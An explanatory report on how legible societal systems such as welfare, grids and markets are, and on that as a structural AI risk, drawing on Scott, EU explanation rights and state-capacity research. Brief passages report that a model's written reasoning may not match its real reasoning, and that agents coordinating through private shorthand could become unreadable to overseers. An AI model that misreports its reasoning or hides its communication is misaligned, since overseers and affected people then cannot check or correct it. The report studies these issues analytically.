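# Legibility of Societal Systems and Its Role in Structural AI Risk

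## What it means for a societal system to be legible

The legibility of a societal system is, roughly, how well people can find out what the system does and why. Societal systems, such as economies, legal systems, science and infrastructure, are large arrangements of people, rules and machines that produce outcomes for a whole society. They have never been easy to understand. Legibility became a topic in the study of AI risk because several researchers expect AI to take over much of the work of running these systems, and fear that the people living under them will then be unable to correct them or meaningfully consent to them.

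The rest of this report uses four systems as examples. An electricity grid carries power from plants to consumers and must keep generation and consumption balanced from second to second. In drug approval, a public agency such as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews clinical trial results and decides whether a company may sell a medicine. A welfare benefit pays money to people who meet conditions set by law. In a bond market, governments and companies borrow by selling debt that buyers can resell, and the current price affects the cost of the next loan.

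Every societal system has users, who are affected by its results; operators, who run it; and overseers, who are accountable for it and can change its rules. These three groups need to know different things about the system.

| System | User | Operator | Overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity grid | Will the power stay on, and what does it cost at this hour? | How much load is on each line, and how much reserve can start within minutes? | Would the grid survive the loss of its largest plant, and who pays for the spare capacity? |
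| Drug approval | Is this medicine likely to help a patient like me, and at what risk? | Do the trial data support the company's claims, counting the patients who dropped out? | Does the agency approve too much, too little or too slowly? |
| Welfare benefit | Is my payment right, and how do I challenge it? | Which rule applies to this claim, and which records are missing? | Does the money reach the people the law names, and what would a change in the rule do? |
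| Bond market | What price can I get today? | Who owes what to whom, and will today's trades settle? | If one large holder had to sell, would others have to sell too? |

No one needs all the information in this table. Knowing the load on every power line would not help a minister judge whether households pay for too much spare capacity. A household needs very little information, at least while the power is on. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a paper on AI in public space, repeats a finding from the study of infrastructure that such systems tend to become invisible when they work, though they still shape what people can do.

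### A working definition

The four cases suggest a working definition of legibility, which does not come from any published source. A *system* is legible to an *audience*, for a *question*, to the degree that the audience can find out enough about what the system does and why to answer the question within a *budget* of time and help. The claim "the grid is legible" is therefore incomplete without an audience, a question and a budget, just as "Lisbon is far" is incomplete without a starting point.

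How legible a system is depends on the question being asked about it. Suppose a benefit pays 400 a month, minus half of any earnings above 200. A claimant who earned 500 last month loses half of 300, or 150, and should receive 250. Anyone with a payslip can check that with simple arithmetic, so for the question "is my payment right?" the benefit is about as legible as a public system gets.

Now suppose that the legislature wants to cut the reduction from 50 cents to 40. The same claimant would get 280, which is again easy to work out. But the payment would reach zero at earnings of 1,200 instead of 1,000, so people who earn between those amounts would become eligible. They would lose 40 cents of each extra unit they earn, where before they lost nothing, and may work shorter hours. Claimants who earn less than 1,000 would keep more of each extra unit and may work longer hours. Employers and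 landlords may adjust as well. The text of the rule doesn't show how many newly eligible people would apply or how anyone's behavior would change, so a person who understands every word of it still can't say what the change would cost.

A system can be legible to the people who run it but not to the people it affects. If an automated fraud score suspends payments, a claimant may have no way to learn why hers stopped. The ministry, however, can estimate the effect of a higher threshold quite well by trying it in randomly chosen offices and comparing them with the rest.

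Legibility also depends on how much time and help people have to understand a system. When a power line fails and the grid's frequency starts to drop, the control room has seconds or minutes, while the inquiry afterwards has months and a team of engineers. The same event can therefore be legible to the inquiry but not to the control room, which was the only one of the two that could have prevented the blackout. Similarly, a claimant with a good adviser can answer questions that the same claimant could not answer alone. Providing more information may only use up the time available. HDI Network's *What is Human-Data Interaction?*, an introduction to research on how people deal with data about themselves, argues that a person who saw all the data that others collect about them would be overwhelmed. People need the data in a form they can understand.

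### Where the word comes from

The term "legibility" came into the social sciences from city planning. In *The Image of the City* (1960), Kevin Lynch studied how people pictured Boston, Jersey City and Los Angeles. He used "legibility" for the ease with which people can recognise a city's parts and organise them into a coherent pattern, as a reader does with a printed page. His account already contains much of the definition above. For Lynch, people form a mental image of a city by interacting with their surroundings in light of their own purposes, so the image differs from one person to the next. This mental map, exact or not, "must be good enough to get one home". It should also take little mental effort and contain extra clues, because a traveller who relies on one blinking light at a critical turn is in trouble when the power fails.

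Lynch argued that legibility matters even though people can learn to find their way through almost anything, because it affects how many of them manage it and how hard it is for them. Among the Polynesian islands, only professionals with long training could navigate, and even the best-prepared expeditions were anxious.

Lynch wrote about legibility to residents finding their way home. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), James C. Scott describes legibility to officials, who rearrange society until it is simple enough to tax, conscript and keep from rebelling.

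Writing about data and AI uses legibility in both directions. Mortier, Haddadi and colleagues (2014), in *Human-Data Interaction*, are closer to Lynch, asking that data and the algorithms that process it be comprehensible to the people they concern. They considered transparency insufficient because the processes are technical and most people cannot work out their implications, and they argued that people need legibility before they can make conscious choices about their data. Malgieri and Comandé (2017), in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists*, then argued that the European Union's data protection regulation already gives people a right to legibility. Lawyers disputed for years whether it contains even a right to an explanation, until a 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice arguably confirmed one, as Loredan (2026) reports in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability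 by Design*. The most recent version concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and act through software tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines their legibility as the capacity to represent an agent's decision-making in terms accessible to deployers, operators, users and affected outsiders. The definition covers several audiences, but it concerns the legibility of a single agent.

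Scott's sense is equally current. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) extends it from states to companies, hospitals and online platforms. A music streaming service, for example, can read only certain aspects of what its listeners do. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) applies it to public agencies that consult residents about AI. It finds from the agencies' documents that they prefer comments that fit their own categories, while the comments that would most constrain the state drop out. Anyone who meets the word "legibility" in a current paper therefore has to check who is doing the reading and who is being read. In this report, unless the text names Scott's sense, "legible" means legible to the people who depend on the system.

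### Structural risk

Concerns about legibility belong to a group that Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, called structural. Analysts at the time mostly divided the dangers of AI into misuse, where somebody uses the technology to do harm, and accidents, where it behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step in a causal chain. Their main illustration was the European railway system before 1914. On one prominent reading, its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a world war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but the example is useful because the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them.

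They also suggested a rough test, which is to ask whether the level of risk would change much if one person had acted differently. They compared situations where it would not to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

Structural risk is risk that arises from how AI changes incentives, institutions and dependence, without any single accident or misuse. This definition is narrower than the original proposal, which also covered how existing incentives affect the way people build and use AI. Most harms have some structural cause, so the category has vague boundaries. A later forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, acknowledges this problem for a definition based on the special importance of such causes.

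The 2019 article presents making AI systems interpretable as a remedy for accidents. The most closely related structural question it raises is whether a technology leads to "greater uncertainty or misunderstanding". *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) brought the idea that a society might stop understanding its own institutions more fully into the discussion. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over societal systems step by step, as AI replaces their labour and judgement, without any sudden takeover. Its proponents hold that these systems have served people tolerably well largely because they depended on people to function, and that AI removes this dependence.

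### Why whole systems, and not only models

Much technical work on understanding AI studies one model at a time. This work is worthwhile, but it may not explain the societal system the models are part of. Suppose a benefits agency runs four automated components. One compares claims with employers' payroll records, one gives each claim a fraud score, one suspends payments on claims with high scores, and one sorts appeals by the amount at stake. Each component has a specification, a test report and an official who can explain it.

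A cleaner's irregular shifts cause mismatches in her payroll records. The mismatches raise her fraud score, which triggers the suspension of her payment. She falls behind on rent and moves, and the change of address raises her score again. Her appeal gets the lowest priority because the sum is small. Every component works as documented, but the system as a whole takes money from people with irregular work. No document records this because nobody was responsible for describing the whole system.

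Although the example is invented, Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR* lists welfare fraud detection among recent uses of AI that fell short of the fairness and transparency that European law is meant to secure.

An auditor who followed a few hundred claimants through the invented agency would probably find the loop without looking inside any model. So a system can be legible as a whole even when its parts are not, as well as the reverse. The auditor's job gets harder when the components are AI agents that adapt to one another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) discusses an argument by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues that the shorthand and private conventions that would make coordination among agents efficient would also make their signals harder for people to read. The paper leaves open whether every action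 has to stay readable or whether tools that interpret the traces would be enough. *The Khipu Problem* (2026) concludes that governance sometimes has to address the broader arrangement of people and machines. Kulveit and colleagues worry more generally that a societal system can drift away from human interests even while each AI in it successfully follows its own local goals.

Societal systems were hard to understand before AI; no one has ever had a full account of what the bond market does, for example. The argument that illegibility is a structural AI risk depends on the further premise that AI will make these systems less legible, which some dispute. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that earlier technologies made government both more capable and more opaque, and that AI could break this pattern by helping courts, legislatures and the public follow what agencies do.

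### Two claims to test

Two claims explain why legibility matters. The first is that people cannot correct a system they do not understand, where correcting it means noticing that it produces bad outcomes and changing it so that it stops. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that an economy run by AI might become too complex for people to regulate effectively. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) describes the danger as people slowly getting used to important decisions whose real logic is inaccessible to those who are supposed to govern them. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) applies the concern to science. Chess players trust an engine's move because the engine wins, and the paper imagines scientific theories that are trusted in the same way because they predict accurately, even though scientists cannot argue about them, extend them or tell when they fail. A drug agency that received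 an application based on such a theory could check the trial results, but it would have trouble predicting which patients the results would not apply to.

The strict version of the claim is that people can correct a system only if they understand it. One clear case of people correcting a system they didn't understand would refute it. The looser version is that correction becomes slower, harder or less reliable as understanding declines. This version is much easier to believe, but it gives much less reason for alarm.

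The second claim is that people cannot consent to a system they do not understand. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that legitimate government requires people to be able to recognise, anticipate and navigate how it governs them, and that disclosure alone does not achieve this. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) suggests that AI agents might reason about law in ways that other actors cannot follow, though they might also make the law more consistent. In the extreme case that Kulveit and colleagues describe, citizens cannot understand or navigate the law without an AI's assistance, and so no longer take part in the legal system as autonomous agents. It is debatable whether relying on such assistance destroys autonomy, since people already hire lawyers. Under the working definition, the law would be legible only with that assistance, and the dispute is over whether such assistance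 should count.

The two claims also differ in who needs to understand the system. To correct a grid, someone with the power to change it has to find the fault in time, and a few hundred engineers may be enough for that. Consent concerns everyone the system governs. A grid that only its engineers understood, however well, could therefore meet the requirement for correction but not the one for consent.

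## Legibility, transparency, explainability, interpretability and contestability

Laws and research papers on AI often use four other words where "legibility" might also fit. They mean different things, and people can have any one of them without the rest. Transparency, as used here, is access to information about a system, such as its rules, code, data or error rates. Explainability is the capacity to give a reason for one output. Interpretability is the capacity to look inside a model and see how it turns inputs into outputs. Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. Legibility, as defined earlier, is an audience's understanding of the system as a whole.

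### A refused benefit

A cleaner who earns about 500 a month applies for the earnings-tested benefit in the earlier example and should receive 250. The agency relies on a machine-learning model rather than payslips. The model estimates each applicant's future monthly earnings from employers' payroll records, and the agency refuses anyone whose estimate is above 1,000, the point at which the payment reaches zero. In March a former employer paid the cleaner 2,600 in overdue holiday pay. The model estimates her future earnings at 1,080 a month, and the agency refuses her claim. This case is invented, but the mistake is related to the one in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which treated a year's income as if people had earned it evenly.

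Suppose first that the agency has published everything, including the program and the model's parameters. The cleaner can download several million numbers and the code that multiplies them, but neither she, her adviser nor most of the agency's own staff can tell from these files how the system treated her holiday pay. Publication still has some value, because a university group with the right skills and a few months might work out how the system works. But until a group does this, which may never happen, nobody understands the system any better than before the files were published.

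Now suppose that the agency publishes nothing, but adds a sentence to the refusal saying that without the payment of 2,600 in March, the estimate would have been 520 and the agency would have accepted the claim. This is a good explanation, because the cleaner learns which fact counted against her and can see that it wasn't a wage. She doesn't learn how often the same thing happens to other people, or whether the model estimates earnings well in general. If she has no right of appeal, she can't do much with this information.

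The engineers who built the model may know much more. If they examine its internal workings and find that it treats any single large payment as a raise, they have found the mechanism behind her refusal and every refusal like it. But the contractor can keep that knowledge private, and it covers only the model. The engineers didn't choose the cut-off of 1,000, and they may not know that the housing office uses the same estimates to decide who gets help with rent.

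An appeal can succeed without any of this. The cleaner brings her payslips, an official adds them up, and the agency pays her 250 a month from then on. Neither of them knows where the figure of 1,080 came from, and the official doesn't need to know because she replaces it with a better one. That may be the best outcome available for this cleaner. But even if appeals were fast, cheap and accurate, people who never appeal would still need explanations. An applicant who gets no reason can't easily tell a wrong refusal from a right one, and many will assume that the agency had the facts right. As long as officials settle appeals one at a time, the agency will also keep refusing people with holiday pay.

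People can come to understand the system without any of these four. Suppose a claimants' association collects 2,000 refusals, along with the applicants' payslips from the following months. In 1,400 cases the applicant earned less than 1,000 a month but had received one large payment in the half-year before applying. The association has no code, no official reasons, no view of the model and no tribunal to go to, but it knows what the system does and to whom, and it has a decent guess at why. The system is now fairly legible to the association on the question of who gets refused wrongly, but not on what a retrained model would do next year.

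### Other uses of the same words

These definitions are not standard, and some well-known authors define the terms differently. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton complained that machine-learning researchers used "interpretability" for several distinct aims, which he sorted into two groups. Transparency means understanding how a model works, which in the strictest version means that a person can step through the entire calculation in reasonable time. Post-hoc explanation covers whatever people can learn about a model's outputs without understanding its mechanism. Lipton therefore uses "interpretability" more broadly than this section does, to include much of what it calls explainability.

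In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford use "transparency" for an older political ideal, that anyone who can see inside an institution can hold it to account. They doubt that this ideal works for algorithms. An organisation can release so much material that the important part stays hidden, and people who do see what is wrong may lack the power to change it. They recommend looking across a system, at the people and machines that make it up, as well as inside it. This broader view is close to legibility in the societal sense.

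Official definitions don't settle the matter either. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) quotes the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, which defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as the meaning of an output, given the system's purpose. This is nearly the reverse of the usage above, in which interpretability is about mechanisms. A reader who finds either word in a law or contract needs to check what it means there.

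Some writers use "legibility" for what the individual can understand. Mortier and colleagues called for comprehensible data and algorithms, and Malgieri and Comandé turned that demand into something closer to a legal standard, which combines transparency with comprehensibility. Both versions concern a person and her data, so the cleaner could have legibility in either sense and still not know whether the benefit reaches the people it is meant for.

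### What counts as an explanation in European law

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 27 February 2025) arose from a phone contract for 10 euros a month. An Austrian mobile operator turned down a customer, identified only as CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to supply that information. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her, which was that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally.

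Austria's Federal Administrative Court found in October 2019 that the company had broken the GDPR. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the company had done enough, although CK had received nothing further. CK challenged this decision before the administrative court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to determine what information the company had to give her. The expert said it had to disclose at least the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert said it also had to list the scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information. She had reason to check it, because the information she had already received indicated very good credit standing, while the actual assessment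 was that she could not afford 10 euros a month.

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the GDPR required. The Court held that CK has a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, however complex the calculation, and must let her understand which of her data the company used. The Court reasoned that the purpose of this right is to help people contest automated decisions, and that the right to contest protects them only in part if they can't first understand the reasons for the decision.

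Handing over a formula fails for the same reason. The Court rejected both a complex mathematical formula and a detailed description of every step because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation. The GDPR requires explainability, and transparency about the code does not meet that requirement. The sentence about the cleaner's holiday pay is the kind of explanation the Court suggested the Vienna judges might accept, because it shows how far different personal data would have changed the result.

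Such an account is easy to understand but hard to verify, and the Vienna expert was concerned with verification. "Equal weighting" was also short and clear, but if the Vienna court's suspicions are right, it didn't describe how the company had arrived at its assessment. The Court dealt with this in part by requiring the company to explain the actual assessment, including any difference between the actual result and the one it had given CK.

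The Court held that a company which claims trade secrets, or wants to protect other people's data, must give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. An official may therefore read a formula that CK never sees, but the Court described the official's task as balancing rights, not auditing the score.

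The judgment came more than five years after the first court ruling in CK's favour. She could pursue a challenge throughout, but few people would do so for that long over a phone contract. The explanation she is owed also concerns only her, so a regulator couldn't use it to learn whether the scores predict unpaid bills, or whether the company rates people in some districts too low.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

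The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, which leaves a gap when an official uses a score to help make a decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fills some of this gap. Its text, as given in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, covers decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They may then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

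The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system. The benefits agency would have to tell the cleaner that it refused her because of an earnings estimate, and could not refer her to the contractor instead. The article doesn't mention any right to see the model.

Article 86 doesn't cover every societal system. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, another law firm's guide, lists among the exceptions AI systems that serve as safety components in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A household that lost power because of such a system would have no right to an explanation under Article 86. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and public values, has published an argument that the article may have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and is overshadowed by the GDPR right. Consumer groups, which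 had lobbied for the article, expect more from it. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from their European umbrella body BEUC, insists that explanations enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, when, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act became generally applicable. In July 2026, however, the European Union amended the Act to postpone much of its chapter on high-risk systems. That chapter's main rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include access to essential services. The amendment didn't change the date for Article 86, but it postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can successfully invoke the right before December 2027.

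The amended Act exempts high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules start to apply, unless their designs later change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs don't change. A benefits agency with an old model might argue that it owes the cleaner no explanation under Article 86 until then.

### The legibility of one agent

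Both European rights concern a single decision about a single person, whereas the Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) concerns a single AI agent and separates its legibility from its auditability. An agent is auditable if authorised parties can reconstruct and verify its decisions and actions, while it runs and afterwards. This requires tamper-evident logs of the agent's inputs, tool use, outputs and reasoning, including the plans it rejected. Legibility requires that people, including users and affected outsiders, can also understand what the agent did.

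Suppose an agent handles the cleaner's claim. It queries the payroll register, looks up the rule on earnings, requests an estimate and drafts the refusal. The log might run to hundreds of entries. An investigator could use it to establish exactly when the agent retrieved the March payment and that it recorded the payment as wages, but the cleaner needs only about one sentence of this. Bengio and colleagues ask developers to build interfaces that combine a summary of the agent's plan with records of its tool use and signs of whether it followed its policies. They ask deployers to choose which consequential decisions the system should flag to users as they occur, because users can't watch every step.

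A readable account may still be wrong. Bengio and colleagues point to research by the AI company Anthropic which suggests that the reasoning a model writes out does not always reflect the reasoning behind its output. An agent could attribute the refusal to the earnings rule when something else in the file caused it. The cleaner would then, like CK, have a clear explanation that doesn't match what happened.

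An accurate account of one agent's chain of decisions would not be enough to explain the results of a benefit system, which come from many agents, officials, employers and claimants reacting to one another. Officials could explain each of the four components in the loop that took money from people with irregular work. Bengio and colleagues treat failures that arise from interactions among agents as a separate problem from legibility. They also concede that an agent could satisfy all ten of their principles and still leave risks that spread through societal systems to people not involved in its operation. They want more empirical research on this.

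Conversely, a ministry that had officials recheck a random sample of refusals could estimate quite precisely how many were wrong, even if nobody could explain any particular refusal. Agent-level legibility would still save the ministry a lot of work. If refusals suddenly doubled, it could find the cause much faster by reading accurate summaries of a few hundred of them than by collecting payslips.

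| Term | Object | Audience | What it enables | How it can be present while legibility is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Rules, code, data, error rates | Anyone with access | Inspection by people with the skill and time | The agency publishes millions of parameters that nobody can follow |
| Explainability | One output | The affected person, or an official who reviews the case | Seeing which facts counted | The cleaner learns about her holiday pay, but not that the agency refuses many others for the same reason |
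| Interpretability | The inside of one model | Engineers and researchers | Finding the mechanism behind a type of error | The engineers understand the estimate, but not what other offices do with it |
| Contestability | One decision | The affected person | Getting the decision changed | The appeal succeeds on payslips, and nobody learns why the estimate was wrong |
| Legibility | The whole system, for a given question | Users, operators or overseers | Judging what the system does and what to change | One audience understands the system while another doesn't |

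## Society legible to institutions, institutions legible to society

A government that wants to tax harvests has to know who farms which field and how much grows there. In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott describes how states acquired this kind of knowledge, called administrative legibility, and why it sometimes led to disaster.

### How states made societies legible

In Scott's account, officials start with a purpose, such as taxing, conscripting or planning. They choose a few measurable features that matter for that purpose and record them in a standard form, so that someone in the capital can use the record without knowing the place. Then they reshape the place to fit the record, because a uniform forest or village is easier to manage than a varied one. If something they left out turns out to be important, the reshaped system fails.

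Scott's model case is the scientific forestry that Prussia and Saxony developed in the late eighteenth century. The state wanted a steady income from timber and firewood. Villagers also used the forest for grazing, berries and medicines, but these uses brought in no revenue, so the state's foresters ignored them. To estimate the wood in a plot, they sent assistants through it with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. The assistants hammered a nail into every tree, and the number of nails left over showed how many trees of each size the plot contained.

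Foresters then began to grow forests that suited their tables. They cleared the undergrowth and planted a single species, often Norway spruce, in straight rows of the same age. The first generation of trees did very well, partly because it drew on soil that the old mixed forest had built up. The damage became clear only after about a century, in the second generation. Pure spruce had disrupted the nutrient cycle between trees and soil, and uniform stands were more vulnerable to storms and pests. Scott quotes the forester Richard Plochmann's estimate that two or three generations of pure spruce reduced production by 20 to 30 percent.

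This was a slow decline rather than a collapse, since a forest that has lost a quarter of its yield still produces a lot of wood. The state noticed the decline only because the missing undergrowth mattered for timber. If the planting had destroyed only the villagers' berries and grazing, the state's accounts would have shown a complete success.

Many other simplifications worked without any such failure. In Cato Unbound's *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), Scott describes a road in Connecticut that people in Durham call the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call the Durham Road. Locals know from each name where the road leads, but an ambulance crew from elsewhere needs a single name, and the state calls it Route 77. Surnames solved a similar problem. A Welshman once gave his name in court as a chain of ancestors, which identified him well enough in his village but hardly at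 all to the court, so the court told him to adopt a fixed surname. Land registers, which recorded only an owner, a plot and a taxable value, replaced customs under which a family might, for instance, gather firewood for itself but not for sale.

Scott argues that the worst disasters needed four conditions at once, and that legibility was only one of them. The state had made society legible by simplifying it administratively. Its leaders held a "high modernist" faith that they could redesign society on scientific lines. The government was authoritarian enough to force the design on people, and civil society was too weak to resist. Tanzania came close to this in the 1970s, when its government moved at least five million people into planned villages. Officials often put the villages along roads, where they were easy to reach, and many farmers ended up on poor soil or far from their fields.

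In such cases, the planners often ignored metis, Scott's word for practical local skill that is gained by experience and hard to write down. One of his examples is the advice Native Americans gave settlers in New England to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. An almanac gives one planting date for a whole region, but the size of the leaves depends on how warm that spring has been in that valley. Unlike this rule, a harbour pilot's feel for the local currents can't be put into a sentence.

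Formal systems depend on metis more than their written rules show. Scott mentions Parisian taxi drivers who, when they had a grievance, would halt traffic by obeying every regulation to the letter. People can lose the skills that make up metis when machines take over the work, and a government that never recorded those skills would have no way to notice the loss.

### Measuring legibility by the ages people report

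The political scientist David Laitin objected that Scott had chosen his evidence selectively, and that anyone free to search all of history can find cases that confirm a thesis. Measuring legibility in many countries, for example by looking at how people report their ages, reduces this problem.

Where few people have birth certificates, censuses record far too many people aged 30, 40 or 45 and far too few aged 31 or 44, a pattern demographers call age heaping. *The Art of Counting the Governed* (Lee and Zhang, 2013) treats it as a sign of how much contact people have with the state. States give people reasons to know their exact age, because it determines when they can vote, work or draw benefits. States also issue documents showing dates of birth and run schools that teach arithmetic. In Soviet Central Asia, a woman's exact age became important once the government demanded evidence of age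 to register a marriage.

Lee and Zhang's later work measures heaping with the Myers index. If nobody rounded their age, about 10 percent of people would report an age ending in each digit from 0 to 9. The match isn't exact, because deaths make people aged 39 a little rarer than people aged 30, so the index repeats the count from ten different starting ages and averages the results. If $p_d$ is the resulting percentage of people whose age ends in the digit $d$, then

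$$M = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{d=0}^{9} |p_d - 10|$$

Suppose 28 percent of people report an age ending in 0, 20 percent an age ending in 5, and 6.5 percent an age ending in each of the other eight digits. The deviations from 10 are 18, 10 and eight times 3.5, which add up to 56. The index is half that, 28, which means at least 28 percent of people would have to change the last digit of their answer to make the distribution even. The index runs from 0 to 90, and Lee and Zhang subtract it from 90 so that a higher score means more legibility.

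Their 2017 article, *Legibility and the Informational Foundations of State Capacity*, applies this measure to 370 censuses from 1960 to 2012. According to Knowt's *Lee, Zhang*, unsigned study notes on the article, the average Myers index was about 8, with Canada at 0.18 in 1991 and Pakistan at 45.67 in 1973. Across the provinces of twelve countries, a one-standard-deviation increase in legibility was associated with about 10 percent more income tax revenue, after adjusting for regional income, distance from the capital, population density and terrain. In a comparison of up to 111 countries, more legible populations also had lower infant mortality and higher adult literacy. For Kenya in the 2000s, a one-standard-deviation increase corresponded to about 17 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 births.

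Lee and Zhang call these results suggestive, not causal. Scholars also disagree about what heaping measures. According to A'Hearn, Delfino and Nuvolari, economic historians mostly take it as evidence of how well people can count, while political scientists and social historians put more weight on state capacity and culture. If heaping largely reflects schooling, we would expect it to correlate with literacy, and the correlation is little evidence of what the state knows. This objection applies less to the tax result, although a province with better schools may also have more of the office and factory jobs that are easy to tax.

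Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues (2020), in *The Lay of the Land*, avoid the problem by counting institutions such as regular censuses, statistical yearbooks and population registers. But a register can be full of errors, and officials can distort good data when they report it to their superiors, so *Population Census, State Legibility, and Politics of Data in China* (2024) treats collection and reporting as separate processes. *No taxation without informational foundation* combines cross-national statistics with historical case studies of Argentina and Chile, and concludes that accurate information helps states raise revenue. The effect may depend on politics, though. *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026) examines the land register that France began under Napoleon, and argues that in unstable conditions the benefits of such a register may not reach beyond the local level.

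### Who benefits when the state can see

Even with these caveats, the statistics don't suggest that people are generally better off when their government knows little about them. A law that promises a pension at 65 doesn't help a woman who can't prove her age, and a vaccination campaign will miss children who aren't registered with a clinic. Scott accepted this, writing that an illegible society hinders any intervention by the state, "whether the purpose of that intervention is plunder or public welfare". He illustrated the danger of legibility with a map that Amsterdam's statistics office made in 1941, under German occupation, on which each dot stood for ten Jewish residents. The records behind such a map could also have helped a city decide where to build clinics.

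People the state can't see may also end up under somebody else's power. Equitable Growth's *What can the state see?* discusses Anoup, a man in the Eastern Roman Empire who appealed for help to the magnate Flavius Apion. Anoup's family had long depended on Apion's. The emperor Justinian wanted the countryside to be legible so that he could enforce the law there. Apion preferred men like Anoup to know that they were at his mercy and that the emperor was far away. *Fiscal legibility and state development* (2024), a study of colonial Mexico, describes the same arrangement in general terms. Rulers who know little about local wealth often leave local elites to govern, and give up revenue and control by doing so.

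Some critics accept Scott's cases but dispute his explanation of them. The economist Brad DeLong argued that Scott had largely reconstructed Friedrich Hayek's case against central planning without crediting him. Hayek had argued that no planner can gather the local knowledge that prices put to use. DeLong's criticism has some merit, but Hayek and Scott draw different lessons. Hayek saw the market as the remedy, while Scott ended his essay for Cato Unbound by warning that large companies often see like a state too. In the same exchange, the economist Donald Boudreaux pointed out that standardised information also lets strangers do business over long distances.

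The political theorist Russell Hardin made a more damaging objection. He thought Soviet collective farms failed because of bad incentives, not because planners ignored local knowledge. If he is right, the farms would have failed even if the government had perfect knowledge of every field, and we can learn less about legibility from the episode than Scott believed.

### When people become easier to read and institutions harder

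Levine observes in *when society becomes fully transparent to the state* that a democracy needs legibility in both directions. The state can't levy an income tax without knowing what people earn, and people can't hold the state to account unless they can see what it does (public legibility). A 2026 conference paper, *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity*, adds that a state also needs to leave its citizens some privacy, because its legitimacy partly depends on doing so.

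In the past, institutions and citizens could often learn about each other from the same record. The treasury used a land register to see what a farmer owned, and a farmer who could consult it saw how the treasury had valued his land and his neighbour's. Clerks worked with the categories in such records by hand, so the categories had to be simple, which also made them easier for citizens to follow. There were always exceptions, such as secret police files, but an institution that wanted to process millions of people had good reason to keep its rules short.

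A model that learns from data removes that reason. Suppose the agency that pays the earnings-tested benefit in the earlier examples used to predict next month's earnings from a short form, and came within 50 of the right figure for six claimants in ten. It now trains a model on payroll, rent and travel records, which comes that close for nine in ten, and it sets payments in advance from the model's predictions. The claimants have become more predictable to the agency. But a claimant can no longer work out from a payslip whether an extra shift would cost her money, because the answer depends on how the model combines hundreds of features and may change when the agency retrains it. Online platforms already have a similar relation to their users. AEI's *James C Scott legibility and the omnipresence of tech* says they seem to possess "a kind of insight into people's lives".

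In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi explain this by a feature that social technologies share. They use "social technology" to mean a systematic way of reorganising relations among people, such as a bureaucracy, a market or, in their view, AI. All of these rely on coarse-graining, which replaces a complicated reality with a summary that keeps only some of its features. For example, a census category is a coarse-graining of the people in it, and a large language model is one of its training text.

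Because a summary discards information, it can favour some people over others. Farrell and Shalizi give the example of nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Suppose the top grade allowed up to 4 percent dirt. The owner of a grain elevator could buy one load with 2 percent dirt at the top price and an equal load with 6 percent at a lower price, mix them, and sell everything as top grade. The farmer with the cleaner grain would get nothing extra for it, and the elevator owner would keep the profit from selling the dirtier grain at the top price. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to organise against a technical system whose bias was difficult to explain.

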